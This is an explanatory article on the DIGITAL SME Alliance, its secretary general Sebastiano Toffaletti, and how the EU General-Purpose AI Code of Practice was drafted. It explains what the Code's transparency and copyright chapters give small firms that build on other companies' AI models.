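# Sebastiano Toffaletti and DIGITAL SME in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

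## Who are Toffaletti and DIGITAL SME, and what is the Code of Practice?

Sebastiano Toffaletti is secretary general of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a Brussels association that represents small technology companies in EU policymaking. In EU usage, an SME (small or medium-sized enterprise) is a firm with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") on 10 July 2025. This voluntary document sets out ways for developers of general-purpose AI models to meet their duties under the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI models, which older texts call foundation models, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products.

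The Code places no duties on a small company that only builds a product on someone else's model. It still matters to such a company because it affects how much information about the model the supplier documents and shares.

### Toffaletti and the Alliance

Toffaletti has headed the Alliance's secretariat since 2008, according to his official biography, *Sebastiano Toffaletti*, from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance. A conference speaker profile, also titled *Sebastiano Toffaletti*, describes him as a co-founder. Much of his public work concerns technical standards, which are agreed specifications that let products from different makers work together. He joined the board of ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, in 2014. He won a second term for 2017–2020 as the candidate of Small Business Standards, which represents small firms in standard-setting, according to the European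 DIGITAL SME Alliance's *ETSI appoints new Board until 2020*. ETSI's *Our structure* now lists him as one of two vice-chairs of the ETSI General Assembly, which sets the institute's policy, agrees its budget and appoints its board. The other vice-chair is from Ericsson, and the chair of the board is from Apple.

According to his biography, he is also vice chair for SMEs at the European Cyber Security Organisation, a public-private partnership, and led the creation of a label for cybersecurity products made in the EU. He belongs to the EU's High-Level Forum on ICT standardisation and to the steering committee of an OECD initiative on digital technology for small firms. His part in AI policy comes through the Alliance rather than these posts.

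The European DIGITAL SME Alliance reaches more than 45,000 companies through 30 national and regional associations, according to its *About us* page. Most of these companies belong to a member association rather than directly to the Alliance. Its *Members & Partners* page lists six full members and fifteen associate members. The full members include Germany's BITMi, the Bulgarian software association BASSCOM and Spain's CONETIC. Membership is open to "SME associations, clusters, and innovation hubs", according to its *Associations membership* page. The Alliance offers individual companies a separate service, the European Digital Innovators Club.

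The figure of 45,000 is therefore only a rough measure of the network's reach. *European DIGITAL SME Alliance*, a page on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, gives around 20,000 SMEs for the same number of associations, though one count may be older than the other. Some organisations appear twice on the membership list. Cluj IT, a Romanian cluster, is a full member and also belongs to a Balkan and Black Sea network that is itself an associate member. The figure is not a count of AI companies, since the Italian branch includes an association of lift installers, and it does not show how many companies have endorsed a particular position on AI. The Alliance drew on SME experts in a focus group on AI for its comments on the original AI Act proposal.

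The Alliance describes its strategy on the AI Act as lower compliance costs for companies together with "strict regulation of AI foundation models". For a small firm, the second aim supports the first, because if the maker of a model has to test and document it, the firm that builds on it has less to find out at its own expense. Some members also stand to gain commercially if customers move away from the largest suppliers. The Alliance runs "Software Made in Europe" and "Software Hosted in Europe" labels, keeps a catalogue of European digital products and promotes EuroStack, a campaign for digital infrastructure from European suppliers. All of these feature on the website that hosts the Alliance's *Tech Sovereignty Award*. The Alliance's *Uncovering Big Tech Lobbying* contrasts its members' position with the financial and political influence of Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Several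 of those companies also develop general-purpose models, so they can both supply a small software firm and compete with it.

The Alliance also has a stake of its own, because it both lobbies on the AI Act and, in a small way, provides services to firms that have to comply with it. It lists EU-funded projects first among its activities, and in AI these include a training programme, the Generative AI Skills Academy. It has also helped develop an online tool that sorts a company's AI product into one of four risk levels under the Act.

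### From model provider to customer

In a hypothetical supply chain, a twelve-person software company in Bologna sells a tool that sorts job applications. It pays a much larger company, the model provider, for access to the AI model inside the tool. When an application arrives, the tool sends the text to the provider's model, receives a summary and a score, and shows them on a screen that the Bologna company designed. A hotel chain buys the tool and uses it to choose whom to interview. The Bologna company and the hotel chain are both downstream firms, because the first builds a product on another company's model and the second uses such a product in its business.

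If the tool starts to give lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, the hotel chain will complain to the Bologna company. The company can test its own product, but it cannot see what data the provider used for training, which weaknesses the provider already knows about, or whether last month's update changed the model's behaviour. It may be one of many thousands of customers, with little power to make the provider answer.

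The Bologna company also has legal duties. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the seller of a recruitment tool must meet strict requirements, and to do that it needs some facts that the model provider holds. In July 2026 the EU postponed these high-risk duties through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, puts the delay at 16 months for the category that includes recruitment, and finds that the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. The duties of model providers had by then applied for almost a year, so for a while the company has a right to expect information from its supplier before it has to meet the high-risk rules itself.

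### The duties behind the Code

Article 53 of the AI Act puts four duties on providers of general-purpose models:

- **Documentation.** The provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, and to national authorities.
- **Information for downstream firms.** The provider must give companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
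- **Copyright policy.** The provider must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
- **Training-content summary.** The provider must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used to train the model.

The duty to inform downstream firms is the most directly relevant to the company in Bologna. Providers must give this information to firms that build AI systems, so the hotel chain, which only uses the finished tool, would normally have to ask the Bologna company for it. Providers of certain open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) explains that the AI Office prepared a template for the training-content summary in parallel with the Code.

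Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. According to the European Commission, the Act currently presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Only a handful of companies work at that scale, but a small firm may well build on one of their models.

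Article 56, which covers codes of practice, makes the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states sit, responsible for ensuring that a code covers at least the duties of general-purpose model providers. It also lets the AI Office involve other interested parties in the drafting (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, European Parliament briefing). This allowed groups such as small-business associations to take part but gave them no say over adoption.

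The finished Code is divided the same way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Transparency and Copyright chapters cover Article 53 and are meant for all providers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter covers Article 55.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers must still comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers can use the Code to show compliance, while those that do not sign must use what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". A provider can also sign only part of the Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show its compliance on transparency and copyright another way.

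In the Bologna case, the supplier owes the same basic information whether or not it has signed. Signing changes how the supplier proves compliance and what a regulator checks. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and promises them less administrative work and more legal certainty than other methods of proving compliance would bring. This gives providers a real reason to sign, but a downstream firm benefits only if the Code leads its supplier to hand over better information than it otherwise would have.

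European harmonised standards will eventually give providers another way to show that they comply with the law. In its call for participants, the European AI Office (2024) said that following such a standard should give providers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities would start by assuming that they meet the law. The Code was meant to serve until then, and the AI Office intends to review it at least every two years.

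### How the drafting worked

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups after an open call for applicants. The plenary, the full assembly of participants, included model providers, downstream firms, industry associations, rightsholders, civil society groups and academics. The AI Office opened the call to participate on 30 July 2024, and organisations had until 25 August to sign up. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice took place* (2024). A separate public consultation had brought in almost 430 submissions. The Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops across the whole process.

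In each round, the chairs published a draft, the working groups met to discuss it, and participants commented in the meetings or in writing. The chairs then decided what to change. A seat in the plenary gave an association the right to comment but no power over the wording, so attendance alone is weak evidence of influence.

Systemic risk also took up more of the drafting than transparency and copyright, the matters of most direct use to small downstream firms. One working group handled transparency and copyright, in separate meetings. The other three, as the European Commission listed them with the second draft, dealt with how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how to reduce it through company governance. By the third draft, 2 of the 18 commitments applied to all providers and 16 only to those with systemic-risk models.

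The AI Office also invited model providers to dedicated workshops with the chairs in every round, because it considered them the "main addressees" of the Code. This makes some sense, since the providers would have to carry out whatever the chairs wrote. The workshops followed Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear without revealing who said it. The AI Office promised high-level minutes to everyone in the plenary.

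The timing gave providers a further advantage. Their first workshop was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs drew on the workshop in writing that draft, along with the public consultation, which was open to others. They did not announce plans for additional workshops with civil society and "downstream industry" until the third draft, in March 2025, when the Code already had its main structure. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained of unequal access in a report that Kroet (2025) covered for Euronews in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

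The time for written comments varied from round to round:

| Version | Published | Written comments due |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | – |

Two weeks is little time for an association to consult its member associations, which may want to ask their companies. The second round allowed almost four weeks, but these included Christmas and New Year.

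The schedule still slipped. At the kick-off, the Commission expected to present the final version in April 2025. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gives May as the expected date. The third draft, due in the week of 17 February, appeared about three weeks late. The AI Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May, and the final text missed that deadline by almost ten weeks. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, the first three drafts failed to satisfy stakeholders. On copyright, for instance, rightsholders wanted strict technical measures, while model providers wanted more freedom to choose their own.

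The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessment of the Code on 1 August 2025 and found it adequate. Model providers' duties began to apply the next day, 23 days after the Code was published. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so if the company in Bologna built its tool on one of those models, its supplier may still have some months before it must provide the full information.

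## What did DIGITAL SME ask for, before and during the drafting?

The Alliance settled on its main demand about two years before work on the Code began. In 2022 the AI Act was still a proposal, and its strictest requirements fell on the company that sold a finished high-risk AI system. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the Washington think tank CSIS describes the Act as product safety legislation. Such laws usually hold the seller responsible for the whole product, which is harder to apply to a recruitment tool whose most important part runs on another company's servers.

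The Alliance raised the problem with members of the European Parliament in its *AI Act Open Letter Supporting AI Innovators*, which 60 companies and business associations signed. Most of the letter's seven demands concerned direct help for small firms, such as guidance, a place in standard-setting, and fines that took account of a company's size. The Alliance also wanted mandatory regulatory sandboxes, where a company can test a product under a regulator's supervision. It asked lawmakers to balance obligations between large technology developers and the smaller companies that build on or use their technology.

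### The argument for duties at the source

In October 2022 the Alliance made the full case for that last demand in *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*. It was responding to what it described as an effort by large technology companies to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether.

Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models, so small firms depend on them and pay for access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. If the law put all the duties on the firms using the models, the Alliance expected compliance to be costly at best and, at worst, impossible for small firms, because they would have to vouch for things about the models that they could not see.

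The Alliance went through the proposed Act article by article, and its points apply directly to the recruitment-software company in Bologna. Article 10 sets requirements for training data, but the company has no access to the model's training data. Article 11 requires full technical documentation, which the company can write for its own software but not for the underlying model. Article 15 requires accuracy and robustness, which depend heavily on training done by someone else. Articles 9 and 17 require risk and quality management systems, which the company can set up for itself, but it cannot guarantee that the model provider did the same. The Alliance concluded that such rules would leave small firms "entirely dependent on the good faith of upstream GPAI developers" (GPAI means general-purpose AI).

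It therefore proposed that providers of the most advanced models bring their models into line with European requirements "as much as possible" before selling access. It also argued that this would be more efficient, because a few providers could do work that hundreds of their customers would otherwise have to repeat.

The argument is strongest for facts that only the model provider has, such as the origin of the training data and the weaknesses its own tests revealed. It is weaker for facts that depend on how a customer uses the model. A provider in California cannot know in advance how fairly the Bologna tool ranks hotel receptionists, because the result also depends on the company's instructions to the model, its cut-off score and the people who apply. The words "as much as possible" allow for this, but the Alliance did not say where the provider's share of the work should end.

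### Size, liability and thresholds

A year later the Alliance added a point about contracts. The G7 governments were preparing guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of the most advanced AI systems, and the Commission ran a survey on them that closed on 20 October 2023. In *DIGITAL SME responds to G7 survey on Code of Conduct* (2023), the Alliance wrote that model developers disclaim liability for damage and warranties about the quality and reliability of their systems. It cited its own research and work by the European Parliament's research service and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk. If these terms hold, a small firm, which cannot inspect the model, may also have no claim against the supplier when the model fails.

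The Alliance asked for duties that increase with company size, so that global developers would face more scrutiny and take on a proportionate share of reducing risk. It also wanted small firms to have fair access to AI. It welcomed the 11 principles that the G7 agreed on 30 October, but wanted more ambitious measures.

The Alliance set out its position in most detail in December 2023, days before what negotiators hoped would be the final round of talks on the Act. Germany, France and Italy had proposed that developers of foundation models regulate themselves through company pledges and codes of conduct. The Alliance replied in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that large providers would then shift responsibility for compliance onto their customers. It wanted very large models to undergo third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body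 checks a product against the law. In a statement quoted in Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023), the Alliance said this would deal with compliance "at the source".

To decide which models were "very large", the Alliance suggested three measures:

- the computing power behind the model
- the number of end users
- the number of business users

The Alliance took the approach from the Digital Markets Act, the EU law that places special duties on dominant online platforms, identified partly by their number of users. Start-ups and medium-sized developers would face lighter rules, because the Alliance did not want to hold back new European models. Its president, Oliver Grün, said that base models should "only be regulated if they dominate the market". These 2022 and 2023 texts quote only Grün and contain no statement by Toffaletti.

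The Alliance also asked for a narrow definition of high-risk applications. It cited research suggesting that the original definition could cover up to 58% of AI systems. That figure helps explain why the Alliance wanted strict rules for the largest models and fewer rules for most products.

The exemption for smaller developers conflicts with the 2022 argument. If the Bologna company bought its model from a start-up in Lyon, it still couldn't see the training data, and under the December proposal the start-up would have fewer obligations than a market leader. A supplier's market share is a poor guide to how much its customers can see. Lighter rules would help young European model developers compete, but could shift some of the burden to the small firms that buy from them.

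### The industry case against

Other industry groups wanted lighter duties for model developers in general. On 23 November 2023, DIGITALEUROPE, a Brussels trade association for the digital industry, published *Let’s give AI in Europe a fighting chance*, a joint statement from 33 industry representatives. They noted that only 8% of European companies used AI, while the Commission's target was 75% by 2030, and that barely 3% of the world's AI unicorns (private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars) came from the EU. They saw European developers of foundation models as a rare opportunity and urged lawmakers not to "regulate them out of existence before they get a chance to scale".

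DIGITAL SME preferred that companies share information along the value chain, from the model's developer to the seller of the finished product. It also objected to a special category for "high-impact" models, arguing that nobody could measure high impact.

The full text, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), puts the cost of compliance at well over €300,000 for a firm of 50 people that places a single AI-enabled product on the market. The signatories attributed the figure to the Commission's own data and used it to argue for a lighter Act. But the cost falls on the product's seller, the kind of firm the Alliance wanted to protect by moving duties to the model provider. How much that move would save depends on how much of the cost comes from finding out about someone else's model rather than from the firm's own paperwork, and the figure doesn't separate the two.

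The objection about measurement is partly right. Computing power and user numbers are easy to count, but they measure impact only indirectly. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a less accurate measure. The Alliance's user counts would have partly corrected for this, since a model trained with little computing power would still have qualified if it had millions of users.

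Information-sharing would meet much of the Bologna company's need if the supplier had to take part. A customer with little bargaining power is unlikely to get the information by asking, and if the Alliance was right about the disclaimers, standard contracts were shifting risk towards small firms. A legal duty to inform would therefore combine useful parts of both sides' positions.

### How much of this became law

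Article 53 of the enacted Act contains such a duty. Some of the Alliance's other demands became law, though not necessarily because of its lobbying.

| The Alliance's demand | The enacted AI Act |
|---|---|
| Duties for makers of general-purpose models | Included, in Articles 53 and 55 |
| Models that meet the high-risk requirements as far as possible before sale | Not included; Articles 9 to 17 still bind the seller of the high-risk system |
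| Third-party assessment of very large models | Not included; providers evaluate their own models under the AI Office's supervision |
| Thresholds for computing power, end users and business users | Partly included; only computing power triggers an automatic presumption |
| Lighter rules for smaller developers | Partly included; the basic duties apply at any size, with simpler compliance for SMEs as an aim |
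| Fines adapted to company size | Largely included; for most fines, SMEs face the lower of two ceilings |
| Mandatory sandboxes | Included; each member state must provide for at least one |

The Act's thresholds came close to the Alliance's proposal. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), written by negotiators of the Act, explains that the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Annex XIII's criteria for this decision include the number of registered end users and the model's reach among businesses. The Act presumes a high impact on the market at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. All three of the Alliance's measures therefore appear in the law, though two of them are only criteria for the Commission's decision.

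The Alliance got much less on responsibility. The Bologna company must still meet Articles 9, 10, 11, 15 and 17 for its recruitment tool, while the model provider contributes information. Article 25 also requires the seller of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the seller needs, and it allows the AI Office to recommend model contract terms. The Alliance had asked for something similar, since its *Artificial Intelligence* page lists contractual clauses among its amendments. But the terms are voluntary, and a written agreement between a twelve-person firm and a global supplier may just be the supplier's standard contract.

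In one way, the Act treated smaller downstream firms better than the Alliance's December 2023 proposal did. It requires model providers of every size, including start-ups, to inform the downstream firms that use their models, unless the open-source exemption applies.

Lawmakers also kept a limited version of the code of conduct that Germany, France and Italy had wanted, but as a supplement to binding duties. The main question for small downstream firms during the drafting was therefore how much information providers would have to give them, and in what form.

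### The Alliance during the drafting

There is no known public record that the Alliance took part in the plenary or a working group or made a submission on a draft, or that Toffaletti commented on one.

The Alliance may still have taken part. The European Commission says the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft through a dedicated platform. An association could comment there without publishing its text. But nobody can trace a particular passage of the Code to the Alliance on the available evidence. Toffaletti's October 2025 op-ed, *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, came after the Code was finished and concerns the timetable for high-risk duties.

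The closest the Alliance is known to have come to the subject is a joint letter about the pace of work on secondary legislation, the detailed rules that follow from a law. In the summary on its AI page, the Alliance and its co-signatories complain that rushed discussions leave industry too little time to contribute and favour large firms over smaller innovators. They also ask for openness about who contributed and object to heavier burdens on European companies than on competitors elsewhere. In the summary, the Alliance does not date the letter, list the co-signatories or mention the Code.

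The letter may still have been meant to cover the Code. A voluntary code is not strictly legislation, but industry groups used the term "secondary legislation" loosely at the time. The *Joint Industry Statement on the Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) from Orgalim, an association of European technology manufacturers, treats the Code as a leading example of it. In January 2025, eight digital lobby groups complained that the Code would add requirements not provided for in the Act, as Stieffatre reported in *Digital lobbies believe AI Act’s “overly complex” implementation risks penalising EU*. The Alliance's letter shares some of these themes, but nothing on record connects it to that campaign. A separate Alliance letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, asks for a delay to the high-risk duties and does not discuss the Code.

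### Other voices for small firms

Other groups that speak for small companies left a clearer record of what they asked for. ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, responded to the consultation on the first draft on its closing day. It supported the draft's risk-based approach but asked the chairs to spell out lighter measures for SMEs and to supply ready-made templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency (ACT | The App Association, 2024). By the third draft, ACT saw progress in turning principles into practical commitments, but found that the process was sidelining small firms in practice.

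Allied for Startups, a network of start-up associations, focused on the burden of complying with the Code. In the *Industry Joint Statement on the Code of Practice on General-Purpose AI*, it and 12 other organisations called the draft a step in the right direction but criticised "unnecessary complexity and burdensome requirements". It had also signed an April 2025 appeal for a proportionate Code, which the Czech industry confederation SPCR (2025) published with the names of other national associations. In May it joined a statement, published by the internet providers' association EuroISPA (2025), which warned that the Code could create legal uncertainty and discourage providers from signing. The signatories also found the Code's effect on downstream providers ambiguous.

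That last concern was reasonable because a small firm that fine-tunes a model, training it further on its own data, might itself become a model provider with duties under Article 53. When the third draft appeared, the European Commission was still preparing guidance on how far the rules would apply to such firms.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit that trains start-ups, SMEs and public bodies to use AI, was more welcoming. In *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers*, it thanked the chairs for the third draft and judged it from the position of downstream firms, aiming to cut the cost and time of compliance. It based its view on reports from participants in its courses and workshops. Of these groups, it had the starting point closest to the Alliance's.

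In an October 2022 text, the Alliance questioned whether some groups that claim to represent small firms really do so, citing a letter from three members of the European Parliament to its president, Roberta Metsola. The members wrote that large technology companies used shell organisations to pose as representatives of start-ups and SMEs. The Alliance named no organisation, so its text is not evidence against ACT or Allied for Startups. Allied for Startups did sign the May 2025 statement with the Business Software Alliance and CCIA Europe, whose members include some of the largest US technology companies, but signing a joint statement does not prove a funding link.

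These groups could also disagree in good faith, because small firms do not all have the same interests. A start-up that trains its own model has to do what the Code requires, so it benefits from a short Code. But the Bologna company benefits if its supplier has to document more.

### The dispute over access

Corporate Europe Observatory based its complaint about unequal access on research with LobbyControl, another campaign group. Euronews (2025) reported their finding that the providers' workshops included 15 US technology companies, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. SMEs, publishers and civil society groups had more limited access. In the workshops open to them, they could mostly only use emojis to vote for questions and comments on Slido, an online polling platform.

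Google made the opposite complaint, that the other participants outnumbered the developers. Both complaints can be true. Only a few companies make general-purpose models, so they were bound to be a small minority in a plenary of about 1,000. But nobody won a point by majority vote, so talking with the chairs helped more than having many allies in the plenary. The campaigners are not neutral observers, though the AI Office itself confirmed that the separate workshops took place. Small firms could still comment in writing, but written comments don't allow follow-up questions.

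The largest companies also had access outside the formal process. In late May 2025, almost two months after written comments on the third draft closed, Amazon, IBM, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI met Werner Stengg, an official in Commissioner Henna Virkkunen's cabinet. According to minutes that Euronews (2025) reported, they asked for a Code that was "as simple as possible", without redundant reporting.

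## What does the Code give small firms on transparency and copyright?

The Transparency chapter is more useful than the Copyright chapter to a small firm that builds on someone else's model. Signatories must give such firms a set of facts about the model and answer further questions, normally within 14 days. The Copyright chapter covers how signatories collect training material and deal with its owners, which helps these firms only indirectly.

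### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out three measures under which signatories document the model, share the information, and keep their records accurate and secure. The Model Documentation Form is a template for the facts they must record, but they can use another format that covers the same facts. They must update the documentation when something relevant changes, such as the release of a new model version, and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market.

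Boxes beside each item show who may receive it: the AI Office, national authorities or firms that build on the model, such as the Bologna company. These firms should receive the following without having to ask:

- the names of the provider and the model, its release dates and any earlier models it builds on
- its general architecture, its approximate size, and the kinds and amounts of input and output it can handle
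- the acceptable use policy, the intended or restricted uses, and the kinds of AI system the model does or doesn't suit
- the type of licence, the technical means of integration, and any hardware and software it needs
- the type of training data, the broad categories of source, and how the provider cleaned and processed the data

Many of the answers will be short. The recommended length is 20 words on the architecture and 300 on data processing. The provider ticks boxes such as "web crawling" or "user data" to show where the data came from.

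Other items go only to authorities. They include the main design choices, how the provider obtained and selected its data, which subjects, regions and languages the data covers, how the provider addressed bias, and how much computing power and energy it used. Authorities don't receive these automatically either; the AI Office must request them, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, in particular when checking a high-risk system built on another company's model. An Italian authority investigating the Bologna tool could therefore learn how the provider dealt with bias in the training data, even though the company selling the tool might not.

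The form has no item for test results. This is a serious gap, because a list of permitted uses doesn't show how often the model makes mistakes.

### What the Bologna company can find out

The Bologna company has until 2 December 2027 to prepare for its high-risk duties, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The table lists what the company needs to know about the model and its own tool, and the AI Act article that makes each fact relevant.

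| What the company needs to know | Article | What the form gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Which uses the provider forbids | 9 (risk management) | Supplied |
| How to connect the model and how much text it accepts | 11 (technical documentation) | Supplied |
| Whether the model suits recruitment | 9 | In part: the provider may describe suitable systems only in general terms |
| Which version it is using and what the last update changed | 11, 17 (quality management) | In part: version names and updated facts, but no list of changes in behaviour |
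| Where the training data came from | 10 (data) | In part: broad categories and processing methods |
| Which languages and countries the data covers | 10 | Left out: authorities only |
| What the provider did about bias in the data | 10 | Left out: authorities only |
| Error rates, known weaknesses and resistance to manipulation | 15 (accuracy and robustness) | Left out: no such item |
| How the provider managed risk and quality during development | 9, 17 | Left out: no such item |
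| How fairly the finished tool ranks applicants | 9, 15 | Left out: the company must test this itself |

The form is most complete on how to connect the model, information that providers have a commercial reason to publish anyway. It is weakest on what the company would need to know if applicants with foreign-sounding names started getting lower scores.

The company can fill part of the gap with its own tests. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. Testing for ethnic bias may require sensitive personal data, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendments extend the legal basis in data protection law for certain kinds of bias detection. Such tests can reveal a problem, but the company may still need the provider's help to find its cause.

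### Asking for more

Signatories must publish contact details for information requests. A downstream firm can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for its own system and to meet its duties under the Act. The provider must supply this information within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request. The chapter allows delay in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them.

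This is the most valuable promise in the chapter for the Bologna company because it isn't limited to the items in the form. The company can ask which languages the training data covers, explain that it needs the answer for Article 10, and expect a signatory to reply within 14 days. A provider that hasn't signed the Code has not accepted that deadline.

The provider can withhold trade secrets and other confidential business information. It has a legitimate interest in doing so, since some of its customers may also be competitors, but it is likely to consider details of training data and testing confidential. The chapter contains no procedure for settling a disagreement. Article 89 of the AI Act lets downstream firms complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach, though a twelve-person company may hesitate to report a supplier it depends on. Confidentiality rules also apply to the information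 the provider shares, which may limit what the company can pass on to the hotel chain.

The chapter's commitments also don't apply to certain open-source models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this exemption to models that anyone may freely access, use, modify and redistribute. Models with systemic risk never qualify. For other models, the provider must publish the parameters (the numbers set during training) and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model.

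Some models that their makers call open will fail this test. A model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider of such a model must still give its customers the documentation.

If the Bologna company chooses a model that does qualify, it doesn't get the form or an answer within 14 days. But it can run the model on its own computers, test it as much as it likes and keep using the same version, so an overnight update can't change the scores. It may still learn little about the training data. The European Commission acknowledges that open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about this, so it still requires these providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

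### The five copyright measures

EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The final version of the Code's Copyright chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, applies this rule to model training through five measures.

Signatories describe their copyright policy in a single document and make particular staff responsible for it. The Code's copyright chapter only encourages them to publish a summary, so a downstream firm has no right under this measure to see the policy.

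Signatories that use crawlers to collect web pages automatically must not bypass paywalls or similar barriers, and must exclude websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale copyright infringers. These rules reduce the risk that the Bologna company is building on pirated material, but they cover only crawling by signatories or on their behalf.

Signatories' crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells crawlers which pages to leave alone. Signatories must also respect other machine-readable rights reservations if a standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically practicable, widely used and agreed in EU-level talks. A small firm can use robots.txt to keep its website out of future training data. As a customer, it also gets some assurance about how its supplier collected web content.

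**Infringing outputs.** Signatories must build in proportionate safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce protected training content, including when another company has integrated the model into its product. Of the five measures, this one helps the Bologna company the most, because it makes infringing outputs less likely. Signatories must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn users about them if the model is open source. Such a prohibition gives downstream firms an extra contractual duty.

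Signatories name a contact for rightsholders and deal with their complaints within a reasonable time. A downstream firm can use this procedure to complain as a copyright owner, but not to get help with a claim against its product.

None of the measures protects a downstream firm from a copyright claim. If the Bologna company adds a feature that writes aptitude tests, and the model reproduces ten questions from a test that a publisher sells, the publisher can bring a claim against the company under national copyright law even if the provider followed the Code in full. Following the chapter doesn't establish that even the provider has complied with copyright law. A contract clause requiring the provider to pay for such claims would protect the company better, but the Code doesn't require providers to offer one.

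### How the two chapters changed

The first draft included a table of required information and listed proportionality to provider size among its six principles, according to RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models* and A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI code of practice*. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (December 2024) turned that principle into specific exemptions for SMEs. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver and Bommasani (2025) replaced the table with a form, and Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) cut the copyright measures from eleven to six and removed the SME exemptions.

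| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer downstream firms | No limit | "In a timely manner" | 14 days, with exceptions |
| Copyright performance indicators | 16, with SMEs exempt from 7 | None | None |
| Datasets obtained from others | Assess copyright compliance | Find out whether crawlers followed robots.txt | No measure |
| Infringing outputs | Best efforts to prevent overfitting, when a model fits its training data too closely | Reasonable efforts against memorisation that leads to repeated infringement | Proportionate safeguards against infringing reproduction |
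| Complaints from rightsholders | SMEs exempt | All signatories | All signatories, with a duty to act on complaints |

Between the second draft and the final Code, downstream firms gained a deadline but lost some information. The second draft would have given them a general description of the training data and a list of the types of high-risk system the model could be built into. With that list, the Bologna company could have checked directly whether its supplier considered the model suitable for recruitment. In the final form, only authorities receive the description of the data, and a general account of suitable or unsuitable systems replaces the list. The final form also omits the second draft's item on test results, which only authorities would have received.

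Dropping the measure on outside datasets weakened the copyright chapter, because a provider can obtain large collections of material that someone else has crawled. Copyright law still applies to that material, but the Code no longer includes a specific check on it. The chapter's coverage of outputs became broader, because the third draft covered only models that infringed repeatedly and the final text has no such condition. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, reports that the chair reconsidered the wording on memorisation because "memorisation" is a technical term with no legal definition.

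### Should small providers have lighter copyright duties?

Associations from publishing, film, music and the press objected strongly to the SME exemptions in the second draft. They argued that copyright law has no exemption for small companies and that the Code shouldn't suggest otherwise. They accepted that a provider's size could affect how it carries out its duties, but said it could not remove them. They also feared that lighter rules would let models trained on illegal content into the supply chain. Many rightsholders are small businesses too, including thousands of independent music companies.

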